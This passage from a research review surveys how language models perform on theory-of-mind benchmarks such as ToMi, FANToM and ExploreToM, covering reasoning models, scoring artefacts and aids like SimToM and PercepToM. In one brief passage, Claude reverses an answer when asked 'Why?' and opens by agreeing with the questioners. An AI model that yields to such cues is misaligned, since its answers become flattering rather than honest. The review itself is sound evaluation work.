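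In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and leaves, and then Adu comes back. Claude's reasoning summary described this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues doubt that the familiar plot caused the error. They suggest the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

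The models' success with the transparent container makes it harder to argue that they cannot infer what is visible. But a character who reads a label is already looking at the container, whereas in Adu's story we have to assume that he glances at the suitcase before going to the chest. A boy who comes home for his flower might well walk straight to where he left it, so the expected answer is open to some doubt. Each change was tested with only two stories, so the results show that the failure still occurred in leading models of 2025, but not how common it was.

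*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) changes the task rather than the story, asking models to write out what every character believes. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box. But when it lists Bob's beliefs, it includes that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, which Bob has no reason to believe. Across 895 stories, the models had particular trouble working out which facts each character had access to. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 for listing the beliefs, on a measure that penalises both omissions and unsupported additions. The task is demanding even for a model that understands the story, because it isn't obvious when a list of beliefs is complete.

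### Searching for stories that a model fails

Ullman found his changes by hand, and developers can train later models on them once they are public. Sclar, Yu and colleagues automated the search in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024). Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories that a particular model gets wrong.

ExploreToM assembles a story from a list of permitted actions. Characters can enter and leave rooms and move objects, as in ToMi, but they can also salt an apple, carry something to another room or tell somebody what has happened. Someone may secretly watch an action, or miss one because of a distraction that the others don't notice. The researchers programmed how each action changes the world and each character's beliefs, so the program can work out the correct answers without relying on a language model.

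The number of possible stories is enormous, so the program uses A* search, a standard method for finding a route through many alternatives. It extends an unfinished story by three actions at a time and puts questions about each version to the model under test. It then continues from the version with the lowest value of

$$f(s)=g(s)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{k}{P}\right)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about the unfinished story $s$ that the model answers correctly. The program also tries $P$ random continuations, and $k$ of them meet the requirements for a finished story, such as three people and two rooms. In the experiments, $P$ was 50 and $\alpha$ was 0.1.

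Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about one unfinished story correctly, and 30 of its 50 continuations meet the requirements. The story's value is 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.44. If the model answers 70% correctly for another story and all its continuations meet the requirements, that story's value is 0.70. The program continues with the first story because the model is already doing badly on it.

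The lowest score was 0%, which Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got on stories with moved objects and secret or distracted witnesses. GPT-4o got only 9% of first-order questions right on stories in which objects moved between containers and between rooms. The answer key seems sound, since a human check of 100 questions matched the program's answers on 99.

But these scores do not measure how often the models fail in general, because the program kept the stories that each model got wrong. A fairer measure is a model's accuracy on stories the program selected to target a different model. On a sample that also included second-order questions, GPT-4o got 68% right when the program had targeted Llama and 74% when it had targeted Mixtral, another open model. Both figures are low for short stories with unambiguous answers, but well above 9%.

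ExploreToM can also produce training material. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, a smaller model, on 79,700 questions about ExploreToM stories, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%. It also did well on new ExploreToM stories with more people and more actions than those it had trained on. The GPT-3 model fine-tuned on ToMi had failed to generalise in this way, so variety in the training stories seems to matter. The ToMi score improved most when the training stories contained questions that different characters would answer differently.

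The gain on ToMi is less surprising given that ExploreToM's actions include all of ToMi's. On FANToM, the model scored 0.3% before fine-tuning and 0.2% after. Sclar, Yu and colleagues think length is the likely reason, because the model had trained on texts of at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a FANToM conversation can exceed 1,000. They may be right, but a model can still nearly solve ToMi without getting any better at following who knows what in a conversation.

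### Belief errors and lost objects

A model may fail a changed story because it cannot follow the events. ExploreToM makes it possible to check this, because all the characters would agree on the answer to about half of its questions. To answer these, a model has to follow what happened but does not have to distinguish one character's beliefs from another's. If distinguishing beliefs were the main difficulty, these questions should be easier than the rest.

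All three models did worse on questions where the characters' answers would agree. GPT-4o got 58% right when the answers would differ and 37% when they would agree, Llama-3.1 70B got 49% and 31%, and Mixtral got 45% and 26%. The researchers conclude that the models lack robust state tracking, the ability to keep an up-to-date record of where things and people are. Much of the difficulty of these stories therefore has nothing to do with false beliefs.

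Sclar and colleagues' restructured ToMi sets have no such control because they contain only belief questions. LLaMA-13B's fall from 77% to 26% could mean that it lost track of two objects in two rooms, or that it could no longer tell what Omar had missed. A reality question about each object would have helped to separate these explanations. The fine-tuned GPT-3 model's results are more informative because its wrong answers seem to follow a rule. A model that had only lost track of events should name various containers, and its score would be unlikely to match the score for the first container three times.

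Extra load is also a poor explanation for GPT-4's 0% on glass containers. The change adds only a few words, and the story still has one object, two people and one move. A model that lost track of the story would sometimes pick the right container by luck. GPT-4 never did, so it must have followed the story well enough to identify where the character had left the object, but ignored the glass.

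## Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length by default, which gives them more chance to take account of details such as a box being made of glass or Sally having left the room. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. The training rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, so it was not obvious that this training would help a model track what a character believes.

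The main comparison on both tests comes from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. The researchers set out to test thought-tracing, a method in which a model writes down hypotheses about a character's thoughts as the story goes on, but they also tested models without it. They used 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, the reworded version of ToMi, and 1,086 questions about 64 of FANToM's short conversations.

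### Similar averages, opposite errors

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 59.5% on ParaphrasedToMi. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini averaged 64.0% at its highest effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons. Despite these similar averages, GPT-4o did much better when the character's belief was true, and o3-mini did much better when it was false.

| Score on ParaphrasedToMi (%) | False belief | True belief | Average |
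|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 |

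DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The scores for both kinds of belief are all multiples of half a percent, so the researchers probably used 200 questions of each kind. The other 200 would be questions about facts, on which every model was nearly perfect. With 200 questions, chance could shift a score by about seven points, far too little to explain a reversal of this size.

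The networks of 2019 often got false-belief questions wrong because they tended to give the object's real location. o1 and o3-mini instead have trouble with questions in which the character knows as much as the reader. A child making this mistake in the doll experiment would predict that Sally will look in the basket, even after watching her see the marble go into the box.

### A preference for the old container

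One possible explanation is that the reasoning models tend to answer with the object's old location. A model that always named the old container would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief questions.

No model was that extreme. If o3-mini's wrong answers always named the other container, then at low reasoning effort it chose the old container for 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 34.5% of the true-belief questions. At high effort it did so for 99.5% and 71.5%. The gap was 28 points at both levels, so longer reasoning made o3-mini choose the old container far more often whether or not the character had seen the move. Worked examples had a similar effect on GPT-3.

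On the same assumption, GPT-4o's gap was 19 points, or 34 with a chain of thought, and o1's was 46 at high effort, the largest of any model without thought-tracing. This gap is always twice the distance between a model's average and 50%. The average therefore partly indicates how far a model's answers depend on what the character saw, but it doesn't show which container the model tends to choose. The gap is also a crude measure, because a model that gets 199 of 200 false-belief questions right has arguably learned something that one scoring 62.5% has not, even if the first makes more mistakes on other questions.

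Other results also fit the idea of a habit. For example, ChatGPT made a mistake about Natalie's ring, and the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested made one about Adu's flower.

The reasoning models seem to fall back on the old location mainly when the story leaves the reader to infer that the character knows about the move. In BigToM's stories, the text makes clear whether a character notices a change, and o3-mini scored at least 95% at every level of effort, while o1 scored about 99%. A model that always assumed the character was out of date could not score that high, provided the 249 items the researchers kept include enough stories in which the character notices the change and enough in which the character doesn't. The reasoning models also got Adu's story right when Lin phoned Adu to tell him about the move.

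### How much the answer key explains

The same pattern could come from ToMi's rule that a returning character sees where the object is. A model that reasons carefully about what people can see might be especially likely to assume the containers are closed, and so be marked wrong on true-belief questions.

The rule about returning characters can explain only part of the reversal, because it affects roughly a fifth of ToMi's first-order true-belief questions. ToMi contains equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. One story of each type gives six first-order questions in total, of which one is about a false belief and five are about true beliefs. One of those five depends on the rule, and so do a few more questions in true-belief stories where Sally returns while Anne is still in the room.

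At high effort, o3-mini got 71.5% of the true-belief questions wrong. Unless the sample had unusually many returning characters, the rule explains less than a third of those errors. It could explain a larger share of DeepSeek R1's errors, since R1 got only 40.5% wrong. Separate scores for characters who stayed in the room and characters who came back would show how many of the errors the rule explains.

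On ParaphrasedToMi, all the reasoning models wrote more when they got a belief question wrong than when they got it right. The researchers also counted how often R1 changed its line of thought, and found an average of 9.7 separate thoughts in its wrong answers and 6.2 in its right ones. A model that simply recognised the familiar plot and gave the familiar answer would presumably write less. The long wrong answers look more like uncertainty about something the story doesn't specify, such as whether Benjamin can see into a drawer. But harder questions could also have led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

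### Is the training responsible?

The researchers suggest that future work should study how reinforcement learning affects the balance between accuracy on false beliefs and accuracy on true ones. Their results show that this balance can shift without it. When they asked four ordinary models for a chain of thought, all four got better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.5% to 70.5% on false beliefs and from 66.0% to 46.0% on true ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B also improved on false beliefs, and their accuracy on true beliefs fell less than Gemini's.

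Reinforcement learning does not guarantee the shift either. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview answered 90.0% of true-belief questions correctly but only 27.5% of false-belief ones. GPT-4o's scores were lopsided in the same direction, but less so. o3-mini's scores went from balanced to lopsided when the researchers changed only its reasoning-effort setting.

Writing out more reasoning seems to be what usually leads a model to answer with the old container. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect on FANToM in 2023, when a chain of thought made most models more likely to leave people who knew the information off their lists. A model that reasons about who knows what may too easily find reasons why a character would not know.

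Training probably still matters somewhat, because the two models differed even at low effort. At that setting, o1 got 98.5% of false beliefs right but only 37.0% of true ones, while o3-mini was balanced. More effort raised o1's true-belief score from 37.0% to 49.0%, so the researchers' statement that true-belief performance gets worse as effort increases holds only for o3-mini, as de Haan and colleagues also point out.

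### FANToM: more reasoning, modest gains

FANToM has no rule about returning characters, and a model that tends to treat people as uninformed should lose few points there, except on the questions about who knows the information.

| Share of sets answered correctly (%) | All | Answerability | Information access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 40.7 | 53.7 | 71.2 |
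| o1-preview | 44.4 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| o1, low effort | 28.3 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| o1, medium effort | 30.2 | 41.5 | 58.8 |
| o1, high effort | 37.9 | 44.8 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 9.4 | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.9 | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's All score from 11.1% to 40.7%, slightly above R1 and o1 at any effort level and slightly below o1-preview. The researchers conclude that training on mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the sample was small. The scores rise in steps of a little under two points, so the researchers must have had only 50 to 60 question sets, and chance alone could move a score near 40% by 13 points either way. GPT-4o with a chain of thought, R1, o1 at high effort and o1-preview are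 therefore too close together to rank. GPT-4o's improvement is large enough to be real, and so is the gap between all of these models and the students' 87.5% in 2023.

The link between reasoning length and accuracy was weak. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its All score from 0.0% to 1.9%, a difference of one question set. On FANToM, o1 scored 28.3% at low effort and 37.9% at high, although the researchers write that it did best at low effort. The difference is about six question sets, too few to establish that longer reasoning helps. On ParaphrasedToMi, o1's average rose from 67.8% to 73.0% with more effort, while o3-mini's did not change.

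The o3-mini results are the most puzzling. At high effort, the model almost never missed a false belief on ParaphrasedToMi, yet it answered every question correctly in just one FANToM set. It got all the answerability questions right in about a third of the sets, and all the information-access questions right in about a third. If success on one kind were unrelated to success on the other, it should have got both right in about 12% of sets. Either it succeeded on the two kinds in different conversations, or it got both right and then chose the wrong belief. De Haan and colleagues observe that the smaller models, which they describe as distilled from larger ones, did especially badly on FANToM, and say that they have no satisfactory explanation.

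Some of the difficulty may have come from formatting the answers rather than from tracking beliefs. The researchers gave the reasoning models extra instructions on how to format their answers, and report that scores were significantly lower without these instructions.

### Better reasoning or more reliable reasoning?

De Haan and colleagues are more favourable. They conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning less easily misled by how a story or question is phrased, but they do not think it gives models a new way of reasoning about minds. They draw on earlier research which found that reinforcement learning helps a model find correct solutions more often, but only solutions the original model could already find in some of its attempts.

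They support this with their own experiments and with benchmark scores taken from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, because of the cost of running the benchmarks themselves. The two papers therefore give different interpretations of the same ParaphrasedToMi and FANToM results.

Every model tested solved the three first-order stories based on the doll test, and all but Grok 3 mini solved the three second-order ones. The models also correctly explained characters' remarks in short stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. They made a few mistakes about sarcasm and double bluffs, though GPT-5 made none.

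Claude is the most informative case because de Haan and colleagues could switch its reasoning off. Doing so made almost no difference on the stories about lies and jokes. On a test with longer stories, in which one character has beliefs about what another wants or believes, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. The difference was larger on the new versions of Ullman's altered stories, where Claude's marks on all 14 questions average 71% with reasoning and 50% without, even though it failed the four questions about objects in plain view both times.

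One of Claude's failures when answering without reasoning illustrates what de Haan and colleagues mean by robustness. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude reversed its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys there. They take this as a sign that Claude could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. That reading is fair, but asking "Why?" also hints that the first answer was wrong. Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it.

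The benchmark figures support de Haan and colleagues less well. The researchers argue that reasoning models did significantly better than most others, especially on FANToM, but they compare reasoning models only with models that answered without a chain of thought. GPT-4o's All score was 11.1% without a chain of thought and 40.7% with one, which was as good as R1's. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare reasoning models with ordinary models that use other ways of reasoning at greater length. The FANToM results fit their view that reasoning makes answers more consistent, but not the idea that only specially trained models benefit.

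The true-belief scores also do not seem robust. On ParaphrasedToMi, o1 and o3-mini improved on only one of the two kinds of question, true-belief and false-belief, and did worse on the other. If they had learned to apply their knowledge of beliefs more reliably, they should have improved on both.

### Right answers without written reasoning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models in two ways to test whether they need to reason at length. The models were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two were of the largest size, and one of those can read much longer texts than the other.

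The models were trained on 3,200 questions about generated stories, none of them from ToMi. Some asked about beliefs up to the third order. In the reinforcement-learning version, a model had to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between special markers. A correct answer in this format earned 3 points, a wrong answer in this format lost 1, and any response in the wrong format lost 3. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In the fine-tuned version, the model learned from the correct answers alone, without any reasoning.

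| Score on ToMi (%) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3 billion | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7 billion, long texts | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Fine-tuning on bare answers did as well as reinforcement learning or better, except with the 3-billion-parameter model, where it scored less than one point lower. GPT-4o scored 62.0% on the same test. Several of the trained models scored about 80%, which may be close to the limit. If the copy of ToMi used for this test had as many wrong labels as Sap and colleagues found, a model that tracked beliefs perfectly would score only about 86%.

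Lu and colleagues then checked whether right answers came with sound reasoning. Reinforcement learning shortened the written reasoning of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter on one set of stories, while its accuracy on them rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied phrases from their instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models still wrote full explanations, and the one designed for long texts kept track of what each character had seen and which knowledge the characters shared.

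To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the reasoning on 600 fourth-order questions for consistency and faithfulness to the story, on a scale from 0 to 1. The long-text model's rating rose from 0.52 to 0.72 after reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 18% to 94.5%. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, had the highest rating, 0.83, and answered 59% of the questions correctly. Higher accuracy therefore did not always come with better-rated reasoning.

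The researchers also gave the written reasoning to a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, to test whether it helped. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 92% with the reasoning of the larger, long-text model, and to 77% when the researchers removed the concluding sentence. It reached 56% with the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, also without the conclusion. The long-text model's reasoning evidently contained most of what was needed to answer, although a trace can reveal the answer before its last sentence.

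Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current tests without the step-by-step simulation of mental states that the tests are meant to measure. This is right about written reasoning, but the fine-tuned models did not necessarily use shortcuts, because a model can compute who saw what without writing it down. A good explanation also doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. The fine-tuned models learned something that carried over from third-order to fourth-order questions and from the training stories to ToMi. But ToMi's stories closely resemble the training stories, with the same kinds of sentences about people entering rooms and moving objects, so a procedure suited only to such stories would carry over too.

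The study does not show where the reversal on ParaphrasedToMi comes from, because it combines all the question types in its ToMi results. A score of 81% could include the same imbalance as o3-mini's 64%.

### Does size matter?

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger sample of 41 models, all with openly available parameters. They did not use ToMi. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out getting snacks. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and they compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge". None of the models could reason before answering.

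Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions. These varied in whether David was present, which place came first and which was mentioned last, but each place always appeared twice. A model that favoured the place mentioned last would therefore have no overall advantage.

Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 people tested, who read one passage each, averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions had a clear effect. Trott and colleagues also tried seven larger models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored higher than 73.4%, slightly below the best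 of the first 41.

Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the final sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". People often use "thinks" for beliefs that may be wrong, so the word hints at a false belief. The effect was about as strong in people as in the average model, and stronger in larger models. Part of the preference for the old location may therefore come from the wording of the question rather than from reasoning about who saw what. ToMi's first-order questions ask where someone will look, so the hint would mainly affect its second-order questions, which ask what one character thinks.

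Size makes a sharper difference when the text states who saw what. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests models on stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must complete a sentence saying what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable or tended to name the last colour. One of them was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

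GPT-4o scored perfectly when the text stated what a character saw, but scored 38.5% on the false beliefs in ParaphrasedToMi. As models grow, they therefore seem to become able fairly early to attribute beliefs that differ from the facts, but larger models still struggle with stories in which they must infer what a character saw.

### Scores from 2026

The newest ToMi and FANToM scores for a range of models come from *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, May 2026), which tested six open models, most of them from 2024. Their accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 76.0% on ToMi and from 37.5% to 66.0% on FANToM. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on generated stories with up to fourth-order beliefs, and this model scored 79.5% on ToMi and 76.0% on FANToM.

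Srishty and colleagues present their 76.0% on FANToM as a large advance over the 0.2% scored by ExploreToM's fine-tuned model. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% in their test before the new training but only 0.3% in the ExploreToM study. The 66.0% and 76.0% are probably the share of single questions answered correctly, which is much easier to raise than the All score. The training can be credited with an improvement of about 10 points. They also call their 79.5% the highest score on ToMi, although they list 95.0% for ExploreToM's model in the same comparison.

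For the strongest models of late 2026, scores on either test are hard to find and may not exist. Researchers now mostly try new models on newer tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max each averaged more than 80% correct without writing out any reasoning. For most questions of the kinds used in earlier tests, 90 to 100% of the models' answers were correct. Models did by far the worst on questions about what someone else can perceive, with the median model getting about 20% right. In *EnactToM* (2026), which tests embodied agents that act in an environment instead of only answering questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 21.2% on the standard cooperative tasks.

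## Supplying one step to find where models fail

A model has to do several things to answer a false-belief question, and a wrong answer does not show which of them went wrong. Sclar and colleagues give a story of three sentences about Alice and Bob, who share a room with two containers. Alice leaves some celery in a basket and goes out, and Bob, who has stayed behind, transfers it to a box. To say where Alice will look for the celery, a model has to:

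- read the events, such as Bob's moving the celery;
- track the state, so that the celery is now in the box and Alice is out of the room;
- infer who perceived what, in particular that Alice did not see the move;
- answer from her point of view, naming the basket although the text puts the celery in the box.

Several research groups have built aids that do some of this work for the model, which also helps show which step the model fails at. If a model's score rises sharply once a program does the state tracking, then the model was probably failing at that step. This inference can be wrong if the aid does more than one step at once. It can also be wrong if the aid just makes the model more likely to name the old container, as longer reasoning did with o3-mini, so the true-belief scores need checking too.

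### A graph for every belief

SymbolicToM, the belief-tracking method of Sclar and colleagues, gives the model the most help. It represents situations as graphs, with a point for each person, object, container and room, and links such as "the celery is in the basket". One graph records the true state, and the others record what each character believes and what each character thinks the others believe.

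The program processes the story one event at a time. When Bob moves the celery, it uses a language model to get the result, that the celery is in the box, and adds this link to the graph of the true state. Another program finds the older links that the new link contradicts, here the one between the celery and the basket. The first program then finds the witnesses, meaning the characters connected to the new fact by a chain of links. Bob is a witness because the celery is in the box and both he and the box are in the room, while Alice is not because she has left. Finally, the program updates only those belief graphs that involve nobody except witnesses.

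| Graph | Where the celery is before Bob's move | After Bob's move |
|---|---|---|
| True state | basket | box |
| What Bob believes | basket | box |
| What Alice believes | basket | basket |
| What Bob thinks Alice believes | basket | basket |
| What Alice thinks Bob believes | basket | basket |

When the researchers asked ChatGPT, without any aid, where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, it answered "the box", reasoning that Bob would expect Alice to know the new location. SymbolicToM selects the graph for what Bob thinks Alice believes and gives the model only the sentences that correspond to that graph, which do not include Bob moving the celery to the box. It also rewrites the question as "Where is the celery?", so the model only has to read that the celery is in the basket.

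GPT-3.5 made the largest gain on ToMi's false-belief questions, rising 78 points from 9% to 87% on second-order ones. But without help it also scored only 2% on second-order true-belief questions. Scores near zero on both kinds suggest that it mostly declined to answer, as it did on the restructured stories. Much of the gain may therefore come from the question no longer mentioning anyone's thoughts.

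GPT-4's results are easier to interpret. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 94% on first-order false-belief questions and from 64% to 89% on second-order ones. It also rose from 36% to 98% on second-order true-belief questions, so the method did not simply make GPT-4 name the old container more often. Removing text had side effects in other models. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, fell from 63% to 13% on reality questions, partly because it tended to name the room when the shortened story mentioned only one container.

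These results show that most models can read a location from a few relevant sentences, but not which step they had been failing, because SymbolicToM does several steps for them at once. It tracks the state, works out who saw what, removes the irrelevant sentences and changes the question.

### Hiding what a character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaced the graphs with a second prompt. Its method, SimToM, first gives the model the whole story and asks which events a character knows about. It then gives the model only those events, tells it that it is that character, and asks the original question. Researchers call leaving out the events a character did not witness "event hiding". The method comes from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place.

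The researchers used 1,000 ToMi questions with corrected labels and offered the two containers as options. GPT-4's scores on the belief questions were:

| GPT-4 on ToMi (%) | No aid | Chain of thought | Event hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, false belief | 2.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |
| Second-order, false belief | 49.0 | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| First-order, true belief | 99.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| Second-order, true belief | 82.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 |

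The rise from 2% to 95% is striking, but the prompt may partly explain the 2%, since GPT-4 got 73% of such questions right in Sclar and colleagues' test. Event hiding lowered the average true-belief score from 90.75% to 81.75%, a much smaller drop than chain of thought caused.

On second-order false-belief questions, SimToM's event hiding did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting. This is probably because SimToM hides only the events that the first person named in the question missed. If the question is where Bob thinks Alice will look, SimToM hides nothing, because Bob missed nothing. The model still gets the whole celery story and has to work out Alice's view unaided.

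Wilf and colleagues then tested a variant of the method on GPT-3.5. The model scored 81% on false-belief questions with event hiding, but 58.75% when a single prompt asked for both steps. In both versions the model listed what the character knew before it answered, but the single prompt still contained the rest of the story. This suggests that events the character did not see can lead the model to a wrong answer even after it has identified them.

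In another variation, four paid annotators, rather than the model, wrote the filtered stories. GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose to 96%, and the researchers concluded that better filtering would nearly solve the test. But its accuracy over all question types was only 82%. Two fifths of the questions concerned false beliefs, two fifths true beliefs, and the rest memory or reality. If GPT-3.5 still answered every memory and reality question correctly, it got only about 59% of the true-belief questions right. A good filter removes the new location when a character has missed the move, but when the character has seen it, both containers remain in the story and the model has to choose between them.

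The SimToM prompt also states some of ToMi's conventions, such as the rule that a character in a room knows where the objects in it are. The researchers report that the rules alone do not inflate the results. But when they added the rules to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose from 34% to 78.75%, almost as high as with event hiding. Its true-belief score fell from 77.5% to 48%. For GPT-3.5, the rules may therefore account for most of SimToM's advantage over chain-of-thought prompting on false-belief questions.

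### Labelling who perceived each event

SimToM combines two abilities, inferring what a character perceived and answering on that basis. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. They labelled every sentence in 600 ToMi items and every turn in most of FANToM's short conversations with the names of the people who perceived it. For ToMi, they corrected labels taken from SymbolicToM. For FANToM, they marked by hand when each person joined and left, and assumed everyone present heard what was said. They call the labelled tests Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM.

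Eight models from 2023 and 2024 first had to produce these labels. On average, they named the right people for 78.1% of ToMi's sentences and 92.6% of FANToM's turns. Most did about equally well whether the belief was true or false. The lower figure for ToMi may partly reflect a labelling convention. The answer key lists only Ella as perceiving the sentence "Ella likes the suit", since she does not tell anyone. A model that adds the others in the room loses a mark, even though the sentence never affects an answer.

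The models then received the full text with the correct labels and answered the usual questions. In another condition, a program used the correct labels to delete everything the character had missed. The table shows the ToMi results for the five models tested in all conditions. The scores without an aid may come from a slightly different sample of questions.

| ToMi (%) | False belief: no aid | Labels added | Missed events deleted | True belief: no aid | Labels added | Missed events deleted |
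|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 | 73.9 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 64.2 | 85.4 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 | 89.4 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 | 45.4 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 | 74.3 | 89.4 | 75.7 |

On false beliefs, the labels helped little and sometimes hurt, but deleting the missed events brought every model to at least 97%, even though the labels and deletions contain the same information about who saw what. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models can infer perceptions but struggle to infer beliefs from them. They suggest that the models lack inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response to something irrelevant.

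Their statement that the models hardly benefit from the labels is too strong for ToMi. The labels raised all five true-belief scores, and the average of the true-belief and false-belief scores rose eight or nine points for every model except Llama. For GPT-4o, that average was higher with labels (85.9%) than with deletions (82.7%). Llama showed the familiar change of preference. Its false-belief score fell 48 points while its true-belief score rose 36.

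The evidence from FANToM is clearer. GPT-4o's All score on questions about missed information was 1.7% without an aid, 0.6% with labels and 57.1% with deletions. Jung and colleagues built a practical version, PercepToM, in which the model supplies the labels and a simple program does the deleting. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with PercepToM, almost as high as when the deletions were based on perfect labels. It scored 24.1% with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 Turbo scored 30.6% with deletions based on its own labels and 33.6% with deletions based on perfect ones. Any mistakes these two models made about who was present rarely affected their answers.

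Weaker models did depend on the quality of the labels. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Llama scored 74.4% with its own labels and 98.0% with correct ones. Even with 92.6% accuracy per turn, a model would label every turn of a typical short conversation correctly only about a third of the time if its mistakes were independent.

It is less certain that deletion reveals a hidden ability to reason about beliefs. Once the sentence about Bob's move is gone, the model has read exactly what Alice witnessed, so it can answer correctly by reporting where the remaining text puts the celery. The aided test therefore no longer meets the condition that the respondent's knowledge must differ from the character's. The high scores show that the deleted text caused the errors, but not that the models can infer what a character believes from what the character perceived.

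### Adding "does not know that"

An aid that leaves the missed events in the text avoids this problem. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) used the Percept-ToMi labels to find every event that the character in question had missed, and put a phrase such as "Alice does not know that" before each one. The celery's new location stayed in the story, so a model could still give that location by mistake. False-belief scores rose substantially, and no model's true-belief score fell.

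Jung and colleagues got a different result with labels taken from the same data, perhaps because the information took a different form. Their labels list everyone who perceived each sentence, so the model still has to infer from the absence of Alice's name that she does not know about the move. "Alice does not know that" states this conclusion. Similarly, GPT-4 mostly solved Pi and colleagues' ice cream story only when the text stated that Anna recognised the contents. A simpler possible explanation is that the model skipped every sentence beginning with "Alice does not know that" and named the last container in the rest.

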